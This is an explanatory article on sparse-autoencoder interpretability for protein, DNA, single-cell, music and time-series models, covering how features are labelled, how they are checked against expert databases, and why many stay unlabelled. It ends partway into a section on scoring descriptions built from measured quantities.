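# Explaining model features when humans lack words for the concepts involved

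## What a feature is, and what it means to lack a word for it

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. People design a network's training procedure but do not choose what it learns, and training gives them a very large collection of numbers with no explanation. One common way to explain a network is to break its internal state into parts called features and give each one a short label in words, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". Researchers developed this approach largely on language models, whose inputs already consist of words. They have since applied it to models of proteins, DNA, music and sensor readings, where many features remain unlabeled. The reasons vary, and telling them apart requires knowing how researchers find features.

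### Activations, neurons and features

A network first cuts its input into small units called tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and single amino acids in a protein model. At every layer it then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 320 entries in a small version of the protein model ESM-2 and 2,048 in the large version of the music generator MusicGen. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the whole list is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

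A single neuron occasionally has one clear meaning, but neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated patterns. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition. A network tracks more patterns than it has neurons, so it represents each pattern as a direction in the space of neuron activations, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. A space of several hundred dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few patterns occur in any one input, so the overlap causes little interference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them to give each pattern its own.

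The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists uses of it for single neurons, directions and components of larger circuits. "Concept" is more troublesome here, because some definitions tie it to language. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the uses of feature-finding, treat a concept as something that a natural-language description picks out. This is sensible for text but excludes any concept that nobody can describe. Barez and colleagues give a more useful definition for this topic, in which a concept is a reusable unit of information that is recognisable across contexts and need not have a natural human description. In the plainest usage, a feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to some pattern in the input, whether or not anyone can say what the pattern is.

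### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For the activations x of one token, the SAE works as follows.

1. The encoder computes one score per feature, a = E x + b, where the matrix E has one row for each feature and b is a list of offsets. There are more features than neurons, often 8 or 32 times as many.
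2. A sparsity step turns the scores a into a code z that consists mostly of zeros. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. An L1 SAE sets only the negative scores to zero and leaves the remaining work to a penalty during training.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the code, x̂ = D z + c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its score, plus a constant c.
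4. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small. For a top-k SAE the loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². An L1 SAE adds the penalty, which gives ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), and a larger λ forces more of the scores to zero.

As a toy example, suppose a network has two neurons and its SAE has three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E equal these directions, the offsets are zero, and k = 1, so the SAE keeps only the feature with the highest score. For the activations (3, 4), the scores are 3 for A, 4 for B and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for C. The SAE keeps C and reconstructs the activations exactly, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For (3, 0), the scores are 3, 0 and 1.8, so it keeps A, and the reconstruction is again exact. The first neuron's activation is 3 in both cases although different features are active, so the neuron is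 polysemantic. For (2, 4), the SAE keeps C with a score of 4.4 and reconstructs (2.64, 3.52), giving a squared error of 0.64, which training is meant to reduce.

The L1 penalty also favors C, because it grows with the sum of the scores. Scores of 3 for A and 4 for B would also rebuild (3, 4), but they sum to 7, whereas C alone needs a score of 5. Unlike top-k, the penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning that it lowers scores even where the feature is plainly present. With λ = 1, the score for C that minimizes the combined error and penalty is 4.5, although the accurate score is 5.

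In practice, the lists of features are long. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, expanded the 320 neurons in each layer of ESM-2 into 10,240 features. They found that up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known biological concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

Ablation means setting a feature to zero to see how the model's output changes. In the toy case, ablating C at (3, 4) leaves (0, 0). Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to push the output towards the feature's pattern. In the toy case, steering (3, 0) with five units of C gives (6, 4). Seed stability is the extent to which the same feature reappears when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

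SAEs can learn different features each time they are trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing just the random seed, and only 30% of the features were common to the different runs. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the older model GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average chance of reappearance was about 0.75, but many features came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

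### How a feature gets its label

An SAE supplies directions and scores but no meanings. To find a feature's meaning, researchers run many inputs through the network, pick out those that activate the feature most, and look for something they share, which they write down. Careful teams also test the result. In the automated version that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model compares high-scoring with low-scoring texts and proposes a label. A language model then marks whether that concept is present in each of a further set of texts, and the label's score is how well these marks agree with the feature's actual values.

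Labeling a feature is easy when the inputs are sentences. One feature in a language model activates on passages about the Blues and Greens of Constantinople, on mentions of the Eastern Roman Empire, and on the French and Spanish names for that empire. A reader who knows a little history sees the common subject at once and can label the feature "Byzantine Empire". This is easy because people can understand the input by reading it, and the label comes from the same language as the input.

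Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden letters. The stretches that activate a feature most strongly are as easy to collect as sentences. A specialist may recognise some by eye, such as those from collagen, which have glycine at every third position. But the letters alone usually tell a biologist little, so finding a common property means searching databases for annotations, the expert records of what a given stretch is or does. Without a relevant record, the biologist gets stuck at writing down what the stretches have in common. Concepts from Swiss-Prot, a large expert-reviewed protein database, covered less than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found. Records are even scarcer for motifs, the short sequence patterns that carry out particular functions. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns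 from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated entries as of 2025, and explains that establishing a motif by experiment is slow and laborious.

For music, the routine fails earlier, at the step of collecting examples. One token in MusicGen lasts about 20 milliseconds, and nobody can hear an instrument or a style in a slice that short. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, ranked whole clips by average activation instead. This gives a listener something to hear, but the clips also contain a good deal that has nothing to do with the feature.

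For sensor readings, such as an electrical transformer's temperature over several days, researchers can collect the windows that activate a feature most strongly and plot them side by side. But any two pieces of a wavy line share many properties, including height, slope, rhythm, roughness and the time since the last jump, and the plot doesn't show which of them the feature tracks. *TSAE* (2026), a proposal for SAEs suited to such data, notes that the study of top-activating examples is well defined for language models but underexplored for time series. In *Dissecting Chronos*, a study of the forecasting model Chronos, Mishra (2026) used a correlation test instead of visual inspection. Mishra generated artificial series with known properties, such as an upward trend or a sudden shift in level, and named each feature after whichever of ten properties it correlated with best. A feature that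 correlated too weakly with all ten was labeled "unknown". Of 49,152 features, 17.2% received a name.

### Three ways to have no word

The other 82.8% may include concepts that people already have, because "no words for it" can describe three different situations. An *unlabelled feature* is one that a given labelling procedure did not label, for whatever reason. An *unnamed concept* is a pattern that people have no established word for but can describe or learn. An *untranslatable concept* is a distinction that a model uses and that has no adequate human counterpart, even after effort.

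An unlabelled feature may still represent a concept that has a name. In the Chronos study, a wiring bug in the labelling code at one stage left 0% of features labelled. Changes to the code alone raised that share to 15.3%, when Mishra repaired the loading of activations, and then to 17.2%, when the code learned to tell upward from downward changes. In ESM-2, one feature responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a named structure that had no Swiss-Prot annotation. Another tracks a motif called the Nudix box, and in one protein it fired where Swiss-Prot recorded no such motif. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the same protein in another database, InterPro.

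Missing annotations can leave even the most influential features unexplained. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) searched a structure-prediction model for the features that best predict how tightly a protein binds a small molecule, known as its ligand. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the ligand, and the researchers could not match them to concepts because annotations for ligands are scarce. Chemists have a large vocabulary for small molecules, but the researchers lacked a dataset connecting it to the molecules in question. Until someone builds that dataset, these features are not evidence that people lack a concept.

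A concept can be explained in a language that has no single word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which has no one-word English equivalent, though a phrase about warmth and cosiness in company conveys much of the sense. Music theory has no name for the bell-like sounds with an audible oscillation that one MusicGen feature responds to, but a listener can describe them. Some patterns take lessons rather than a phrase to convey, such as the chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that researchers taught to four leading grandmasters. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish having a word for something from having a representation of it. Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while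 English speakers can call both "blue" and still see the difference.

The same paper defines the remaining case. Let M be the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and let H be the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The untranslatable concepts are X = M \ H, everything in M that is not in H. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether X has any members in a trained model as an empirical question. Hewitt and colleagues allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, even if the description is long and cumbersome. If so, X might be empty, and every concept without a word would merely be unnamed.

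Much of this disagreement is about what "adequately" means. Suppose that four pages of text let a reader predict when a feature will activate, but that no reader can hold the idea in mind or use it for anything else. The text counts as a translation if the standard is prediction, but probably not if it is understanding. Success also depends on who is trying to learn the concept. The chess researchers chose grandmasters because such players knew enough chess to have a chance of learning the new concepts. If a group of beginners had failed at the same lessons, that would have been little evidence about what people can learn. A claim that a concept is untranslatable therefore needs a record of serious attempts by people well placed to succeed, and a later success would still refute it.

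Even when a feature has a label, the label may not describe it accurately. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text's tone was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the unit tracks something systematically different from what people mean by sentiment, and they would rather use a new word for it than let the familiar one hide the difference.

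### Identifying a feature and interpreting it

Researchers can learn a good deal about a feature without settling what it means. Pierucci and colleagues count an internal representation as identified once researchers can specify how to locate it, reproduce its pattern of activation, and intervene on it with stable effects. Interpretation is the further step of saying, in human concepts, what distinction it encodes. Researchers can therefore experiment on an identified feature even if its only label is a number or a set of coordinates. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on a related distinction from the philosophy of mind, between a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational item that does the representing, and its content, the thing represented. Someone who reports "a feature for refusal" is making a claim about each, and the two claims need separate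 evidence.

Researchers can identify a feature before they have a name for it. Mishra ablated features of Chronos in 392 separate experiments, and the forecasts got worse every time, though most features in the model had no name. These results tie the features to the model's behaviour, which is a large part of identification, and they don't depend on the labels. A feature can also have a convincing label without being well identified. Its activations may correlate with a familiar property even though ablating it changes almost nothing, or it may disappear when someone retrains the SAE.

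The experiments on GPT-2 complicate that last possibility. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that failed to reappear were mostly triggers for surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and that removing them did little damage to the model's predictions. Together, though, these features filled much the same region of the activation space in every run. The SAEs covered it with different sets of directions, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. For this group of features, researchers can identify the region, but a label for any single direction within it describes an arbitrary result of one training run.

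## Checking features against expert databases in proteins, DNA and cells

Biologists have recorded much of what they know about particular proteins, stretches of DNA and groups of genes in databases that a computer can search. Researchers can therefore label features without looking at examples one by one. They compare the places where a feature activates with the places where a database lists some concept, and if the two agree well enough, they label the feature with that concept. This works for tens of thousands of features at a time and gives every label a score. But it can only produce labels that a database already contains, and a feature without a match could be anything from noise to unknown biology.

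### How a match becomes a label

A zinc finger is a small protein domain that folds around a zinc ion. A domain is a section of a protein that folds as a unit, and biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. To test whether a feature detects zinc fingers, researchers start by running a large set of annotated proteins through the model.

1. They choose an activation threshold and count the feature as active at every residue where its score is above the threshold.
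2. They compute precision, the share of those active residues that lie inside an annotated zinc finger.
3. They compute recall, the share of annotated zinc fingers that contain at least one active residue.
4. They combine the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect match and low if either part is low.
5. They label the feature "zinc finger" if F1 exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.5.

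Suppose the feature is active at 100 residues, and 80 of them lie in annotated zinc fingers. The proteins contain 20 annotated zinc fingers, and the feature is active in 10 of them. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62, so the feature gets the label.

If we delete half of the zinc-finger annotations at random but keep the model, feature and proteins the same, on average 40 of the 100 active residues still lie in an annotated zinc finger, so precision drops to 0.4. The feature is active in five of the ten remaining annotated zinc fingers, so recall is still 0.5. F1 falls to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, and the feature loses its label even though it hasn't changed.

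If a database lists a fraction p of the true occurrences of a concept and omits the rest at random, measured precision is multiplied by p and recall stays about the same. Even a perfect detector then gets an F1 score of only 2p / (1 + p), which is below 0.5 whenever p is less than one third. A feature could therefore track a well-known concept perfectly and still go unlabelled because curators have not yet annotated most of the proteins in which the concept occurs.

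The score also depends on how recall is counted. Simon and Zou, who designed this version of the score for their study of the protein model ESM-2, describe a feature that activates on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All of its activations in the test proteins were correct. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so counting by residue gives a recall of 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02. Counting whole domains raises both recall and F1 to 1. Counting domains is fairer to a precise feature, but the resulting label, "tyrosine recombinase domain", leaves out the two positions that make the feature distinctive.

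### Proteins

Simon and Zou compared SAE features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, including domains, binding sites and motifs. They searched 25,000 proteins for feature-concept pairs with an F1 above 0.5, and counted only the pairs that passed again in another 25,000. SAE features matched up to 143 different concepts, while the model's neurons matched 15.

The count of up to 2,548 matching features per layer needs care, because it would be a quarter of the layer's features, while the labelled share across layers is under 20%. The paper's methods section describes counting feature–concept pairs, so a feature that matches two overlapping concepts may be counted twice. Under either reading, the SAE has far more matches than the neurons.

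As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, destroying what it had learned in training, and trained new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. A match to a domain or binding site is therefore evidence that ESM-2 learned something, but a match to one amino acid is not, because the input letters alone can produce it.

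A label can pass the threshold and still be inaccurate. In one cluster, three features matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial membrane proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the feature scoring 0.998 is specific to these receptors. The other two activate on beta barrels in many proteins, so their labels are too narrow and "beta barrel" would describe these features better. The tyrosine recombinase label, by contrast, is too broad for its feature.

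The scoring counts every activation outside an annotated region as an error, and Simon and Zou checked some of these errors by hand. Besides the missing Nudix motif, they found a feature that activated on a stretch of about 80 residues typical of peptidase S1, a domain of protein-cutting enzymes. Swiss-Prot did not list this domain for the protein, but InterPro did. A third feature pointed to unrecorded binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Simon and Zou say these proposed sites need further validation.

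A reviewer of the study on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether ordinary tools would have filled the same gaps. Biologists routinely use a program called BLAST to find similar proteins and copy their annotations, and TrEMBL, a companion database to Swiss-Prot, holds annotations that software assigns. The objection is a good one because, in the two cases that InterPro confirmed, the missing fact was already on record elsewhere, so the features corrected a database without adding to what biologists knew.

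Laboratory measurements offer a check that does not depend on annotations. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of one protein, each with a small change, and measure how well each variant works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that the more positions at which a mutation silenced an annotation-matched feature, the more function the protein lost in these experiments. The SAE was not trained on these measurements, so the matched features, at least as a group, track something relevant to how well the protein works.

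Larger protein models yield more matches. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 that Simon and Zou had studied with a 3-billion-parameter version, using 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and SAEs of 20,480 features. They tested a top-k SAE and a Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activations from a small group of features, then from progressively larger groups that each include the one before, so that the earliest features learn broad patterns. On the large model, each kind of SAE matched 233 concepts, or 49%. On the small model, the Matryoshka SAE matched 72 and the top-k SAE 95. The choice of SAE made little difference compared with the size of the model. A later version of Simon and Zou's study also found substantially more concepts in a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 than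 in the small one.

The gains in the 3-billion-parameter model were uneven. Its SAEs matched about 76% of the 256 domain concepts, but only 5 of the 15 zinc-finger concepts and 5 or 6 of the 37 motifs. The scoring method may explain part of this difference. A long domain counts as found if the feature is active at any one of its residues, and stray activations are more likely to land inside a long region than a short one, so high recall and precision are both easier to reach for long concepts.

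The 49% figure is a share of concepts, not of features. Parsan and colleagues found 2,677 matching pairs of features and concepts with the better of the two SAEs on the large model. Even if every pair involved a different feature, only 13% of the SAE's 20,480 features would have a label. The SAE also had no matching feature for 243 concepts that biologists have words for.

Neither study shows how many matches would arise by chance, and with thousands of features and hundreds of concepts, some will. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) controlled for this in their labelling rule. RumiFold is a general-purpose chat model that they trained to predict a protein's three-dimensional structure and then to answer questions about the protein. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the internal values the model uses to answer, and compared the features with more than 9,000 concepts from Swiss-Prot.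 Most of these concepts were properties of whole proteins, such as the protein's family. A feature received a label only if it predicted a concept in held-out proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size did. By this rule, 13.7% of the trained features got a label, against 1.1% for the untrained SAE.

This comparison tests something different from the shuffled-weights control. Lu and colleagues kept the protein model intact and used an untrained SAE, so their result shows that the directions a trained SAE learns match known concepts far more often than arbitrary directions in the same activations do. It does not show that the concepts come from what the protein model learned, so a complete study would include both controls.

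Most of the labelled features in RumiFold detect a protein family or domain by activating on a few residues in each member. About one in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue. One such feature detects histidines that bind ubiquinone, a small molecule that carries electrons in cells, with an F1 of 0.96. Another detects cysteines that form disulfide bonds, with an F1 of 0.75. Lu and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because they count a missing annotation as a negative, as in the zinc-finger example.

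They also found that RumiFold had fewer labelled features than ESM-C, the protein model that supplies its input, but more of the specific features that a biologist would most like to find. An SAE trained directly on that input had 21.3% of its features labelled, but most of those detect protein families. Only 7 of 69 concepts for active sites, the places where an enzyme does its chemistry, had a dedicated feature in ESM-C, compared with 19 in RumiFold after its training on protein function.

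### DNA

DNA databases mark genes, the boundaries within them, and the short sequences where regulatory proteins attach. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, applied the InterPLM scoring to HyenaDNA, a small model that reads the human genome one base at a time. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features and compared those features with binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. They took the sites from the JASPAR database and made the comparison on human chromosome 14.

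Some features matched the binding sites of particular factors. Their precision was fairly high but their recall varied, so an active feature was usually at a listed site, but many listed sites had no active feature. Other features matched single bases, including one that was active at the cytosines (the letter C) throughout a 500-base stretch.

Simon and Zou's shuffled model produced single-letter features without having learned anything, so we learn little about HyenaDNA from a cytosine detector. The binding-site features are more interesting, but Guan and colleagues report neither the share of features that matched nor a random control. JASPAR's sites are themselves predictions, made by software that scans the genome for sequences resembling a factor's known pattern. Agreement with them suggests that the feature responds to the pattern, but doesn't show whether the factor attaches at that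 spot in a living cell.

The best-known features of a DNA model come from Evo 2, a much larger model trained on genomes from all domains of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Its SAE has 32,768 features. They started from a concept and searched for its features by contrasting sequences that contain the concept with sequences that do not, rather than interpreting each feature in turn. They searched for features for coding regions, the parts of DNA that specify proteins, as follows.

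1. Run a long stretch of DNA through the model and record all 32,768 feature scores at every base.
2. Average each feature's score over the bases in coding regions, and average it separately over the other bases.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Keep the ten or so features with the largest differences as candidates, and test them with F1.

Subtraction matters because the most active features in coding DNA may have nothing to do with coding. Suppose feature A responds to bacterial DNA in general. In DNA from a bacterium, it averages 0.9 both in coding regions and elsewhere, while feature B averages 0.6 in coding regions and 0.1 elsewhere. Ranking by activity in coding regions alone would put A first. Subtracting the average elsewhere gives 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks first instead.

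This kind of search is quick, and others have used it on proteins. *G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* uses it to find ESM-2 features that are more active inside RNA-binding domains than outside them. But the search can only find features for concepts that the researcher can already name and mark in a sequence. A successful search for twenty concepts would leave the great majority of the 32,768 features unexamined, with no estimate of how many could be named.

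Brixi and colleagues associated feature 19746 in Evo 2 with prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages with DNA language models, later tested this feature independently on all the genomes in its test set. In some genomes, the feature was active in the prophage regions and quiet elsewhere. In others, the signal was noisy or the feature was active where there was no prophage. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier also built on Evo 2. That is a respectable result for a feature that nobody trained to find prophages. Still, the failures in particular genomes suggest that the feature tracks something that often, but not always, accompanies prophages, and a test on a few well-chosen genomes could easily have missed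 this.

### Cells

Single-cell models take gene expression as input, meaning how active each of thousands of genes is in one cell. Geneformer represents a cell as a list of genes ordered by activity, and scGPT represents it as a set of genes, each paired with its expression value. In both models a token is a gene, so a feature activates on certain genes in certain cells.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE on each layer of Geneformer and scGPT. This produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT, excluding features that were never active. The Geneformer activations came from 2,000 cells of K562, a line of human leukaemia cells grown for research. The scGPT activations came from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

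A gene has no position inside a zinc finger or a binding site, so Kendiukhov used another kind of match. For each feature, the test takes the 20 genes on which it is most active and checks whether any group of genes in five databases contains more of them than chance would explain. The databases cover biological processes, pathways, interactions between proteins, and the target genes of transcription factors. Suppose a pathway contains 5% of all the genes in the comparison. Twenty genes drawn at random would include one of its members on average. Eight members would turn up by chance less than once in 100,000 draws, so a feature with eight would get the pathway as an annotation. (The real threshold also has to correct for the large number of groups that the test goes through.)

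By this test, 52.4% of the Geneformer features and 31.0% of the scGPT features had at least one annotation. These shares are much higher than those for proteins, but the test is also easier to pass. The feature in the example is annotated even though twelve of its twenty genes have no known connection with the pathway. A feature needs only one matching group to count as annotated, and the annotated Geneformer features had nearly eight each on average. An annotation shows that a feature's top genes have something in common, but it doesn't predict where the feature will activate.

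In Geneformer, the share of annotated features was 57% to 59% in the first two layers, fell to 45.4% in layer 8 (counting from 0), and recovered to about 56% a few layers later before dropping again. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers hold intermediate results, which are harder to match with a single database term. In scGPT, the share stayed between 28.7% and 33.9%, with no clear dip.

Kendiukhov then asked whether the unannotated features might be noise. Noise features should not be regularly active alongside meaningful ones, so Kendiukhov measured which features were active together more often than chance predicts and grouped them into modules, 6 to 12 per layer. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features shared a module with annotated features. A second analysis gave weaker evidence that the unannotated features are meaningful, because only 2% to 3% of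 them formed clusters of their own with similar lists of genes.

Kendiukhov raises three objections to the co-activation argument. First, the modules are few and large, and cover at least 96% of all features, so a feature would almost inevitably share one with annotated features. Second, features may be active together because they share statistical properties, such as how often they are active, even if they have no biology in common. Third, nobody perturbed the unannotated features to test for biological effects. Kendiukhov concludes that most of these features are probably not random noise, which is a much weaker claim than that they are biologically meaningful.

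The atlas's own counts support the first objection. In layer 5, only 104 of 4,576 features belonged to no module, and 103 of those were unannotated. Being outside every module is therefore a useful warning sign, and these 103 features are the best candidates for noise. The other 2,090 unannotated features in that layer do belong to modules, but this is very little evidence about whether they are noise.

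Kendiukhov tested whether annotated features do what their annotations suggest by setting each of 50 richly annotated Geneformer features in layer 11 to zero in 200 cells. He compared the change in the model's output for genes that fit the annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio of the first to the second was 2.36. The ratio was over 2 for 30 of the 50 features, and 114.5 for one annotated "negative regulation of cell differentiation". Part of this difference is expected from the design, because each annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and setting the feature to zero removes the most there. The experiment left out unannotated features, so it doesn't show whether they matter.

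The same experiment failed on scGPT, where the median ratio was 0.98 and none of 50 features reached 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to a flaw in the set-up: every gene was given the value 1.0 because the original expression values had been lost. That may well be right, but until someone repeats the test with real values, the evidence that features affect the genes in their annotations comes only from Geneformer.

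The most demanding test was whether Geneformer represents which transcription factor controls which genes. If it does, turning down a factor should change the features connected with its targets. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which biologists had turned down genes one at a time in K562 cells, and selected 100 of these genes, 48 of them transcription factors with known targets. Of the 100 interventions, 92 altered at least one feature. But the altered features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the mark of success.

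One possible reason was that the SAE had been trained on a single type of cell. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells, and the best result rose to 5 of 48. None of these five factors was among the original three. If the features captured real regulatory links, the same factors should have passed both times, so the hits look like chance. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three hits in 48 tests.

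Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, and that the model has learned which genes tend to be active together but hardly anything about which gene controls which. This is plausible and agrees with Kendiukhov's earlier work on the model's attention mechanism, but the control does not fully establish it. The control rules out a narrow choice of training cells as the cause, but both rounds used the same list of known targets, TRRUST, which Kendiukhov acknowledges contains only a fraction of the true ones. A feature that responded correctly to an unlisted target would have counted as a miss in both rounds.

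Either way, the result is a reason to read labels cautiously. A feature whose top genes are the known targets of some transcription factor would be labeled with that factor, but the perturbation test gives almost no support for the idea that the model represents the factor's control over those genes.

### Why a feature might have no label

How many features count as unlabelled depends heavily on the rule, as the studies of proteins and cells show.

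| Study | Model | Rule for a label | Features labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | F1 above 0.5 with one of 433 concepts | under 20% |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | F1 above 0.5 with one of 476 concepts | at most 13% |
| Lu and colleagues | RumiFold | better match than an untrained SAE, over 9,000 concepts | 13.7% |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | top 20 genes overlap with one known group | 52.4% |
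| Kendiukhov | scGPT | top 20 genes overlap with one known group | 31.0% |

An unlabelled feature has at least five possible explanations, and database matching alone cannot distinguish between them. The remainder in each row therefore does not measure the share of a model's knowledge that lies beyond human concepts.

The most ordinary explanation for a feature that matches no annotation is a gap in the database. Researchers can look for the missing record in other databases, as Simon and Zou did with InterPro, or run a BLAST search to see whether the proteins that activate the feature resemble annotated ones. They can also measure how much gaps matter by hiding a known share of the annotations and counting how many labelled features lose their labels. If hiding a fifth of the annotations removes half of the labels, the real gaps are probably leaving many features unlabelled too.

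A feature may also go unlabeled because it mixes familiar concepts. Suppose half of a feature's activations are in zinc fingers and half are in signal peptides, the short tags that direct a protein out of the cell, and it finds 40% of each. For either concept, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.4, so its F1 is 0.44 and it gets no label. Scored against "zinc finger or signal peptide", its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.57. To check for such mixtures, researchers can score features against combinations of concepts, or train a larger SAE and see whether the feature splits into parts that have names. Because thousands of concepts allow millions of combinations, they also need to run the same search on an untrained SAE to see how many matches occur by chance.

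The SAE itself may have produced the feature. An SAE must divide the activations up somehow, and some of its directions may reflect the random start or the training settings more than the model. The basic control is to retrain with another seed, and Paulo and Belrose's results on a language model show how many features this can rule out. Shuffling the model's weights tests for features that come from the raw input. In *SAE-RNA*, a study of features in a model of RNA, Kim and Nam (2026) warn that the choice of threshold, sparsity penalty and layer can change which features stand out. They add that without outside labels or independent validation, it is hard to tell a real motif from a correlated sequence pattern or noise. A feature that appears under only one combination of settings is a poor candidate for a discovery.

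Some stable features may be intermediate steps in the model's computation that correspond to nothing in biology, much as carrying a digit in long addition is part of the method and not a fact about the things being added. The dip in annotations in Geneformer's middle layers fits this idea, but scGPT has no such dip. Ablation can at least show whether a feature affects later computation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, set each of 4,065 features in Geneformer's layer 5 to zero in turn and counted how many features in three later layers changed markedly. Of the 20 features that affected the most later features, 8 had no annotation.

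This result supports Kendiukhov's claim that studies which examine only annotated features miss some of the most important ones. Unannotated features made up 46% of all the features in the experiment and 40% of the top 20, about what one would expect if annotation and influence were unrelated, so the result does not mean that unannotated features are especially important. It does count against the idea that they are mostly noise, because noise should not have so many downstream effects. It cannot show whether a feature represents an internal step or an undiscovered biological pattern, because ablating either would disturb the later layers.

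The remaining possibility is new biology, a real pattern in proteins or cells that nobody has yet described. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found ESM-2 features that help to predict properties such as a protein's stability at high temperature. Some corresponded to known causes. Adams and colleagues hypothesise that the features without a known function play a role in mechanisms that biologists have not yet identified. Predictive success alone cannot confirm this, because a feature can predict heat stability by recognising a family of proteins from heat-loving bacteria.

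A convincing case would begin with a feature that reappears when the SAE is retrained, disappears when the model's weights are shuffled, and matches nothing in other databases and no combination of known concepts. Researchers would then use the feature to make a prediction they could test in a laboratory. For instance, they might predict that changing two particular residues will make a protein less stable while changing their neighbours will not, then make the altered proteins and measure their stability. A feature that reflects only an internal step of the model's computation could pass every test run on the model, but there would be no reason to expect it to predict the laboratory results.

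## Describing features by measured quantities instead of names

A feature that matches no database entry still activates at particular places in the data, and researchers can measure what is there. They can compute how sharply a protein chain bends at each residue, the pitch of a recording at each moment, or the slope of a temperature curve. They then test whether these quantities, known as descriptors, predict where the feature is active. The resulting description might be "active where the chain bends sharply and few residues from distant parts of the chain are nearby", which would work just as well if biologists had no term for such places.

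People still have to choose what to measure. The scores are also easy to misread, because a description can score far better than chance and still be wrong about most of the places it picks out.

### Scoring a description made of numbers

The simplest description uses a single descriptor, and its score is the correlation r between the descriptor and the feature's activity. The square of r is the share of the variation in activity that the descriptor accounts for, so a descriptor with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation.

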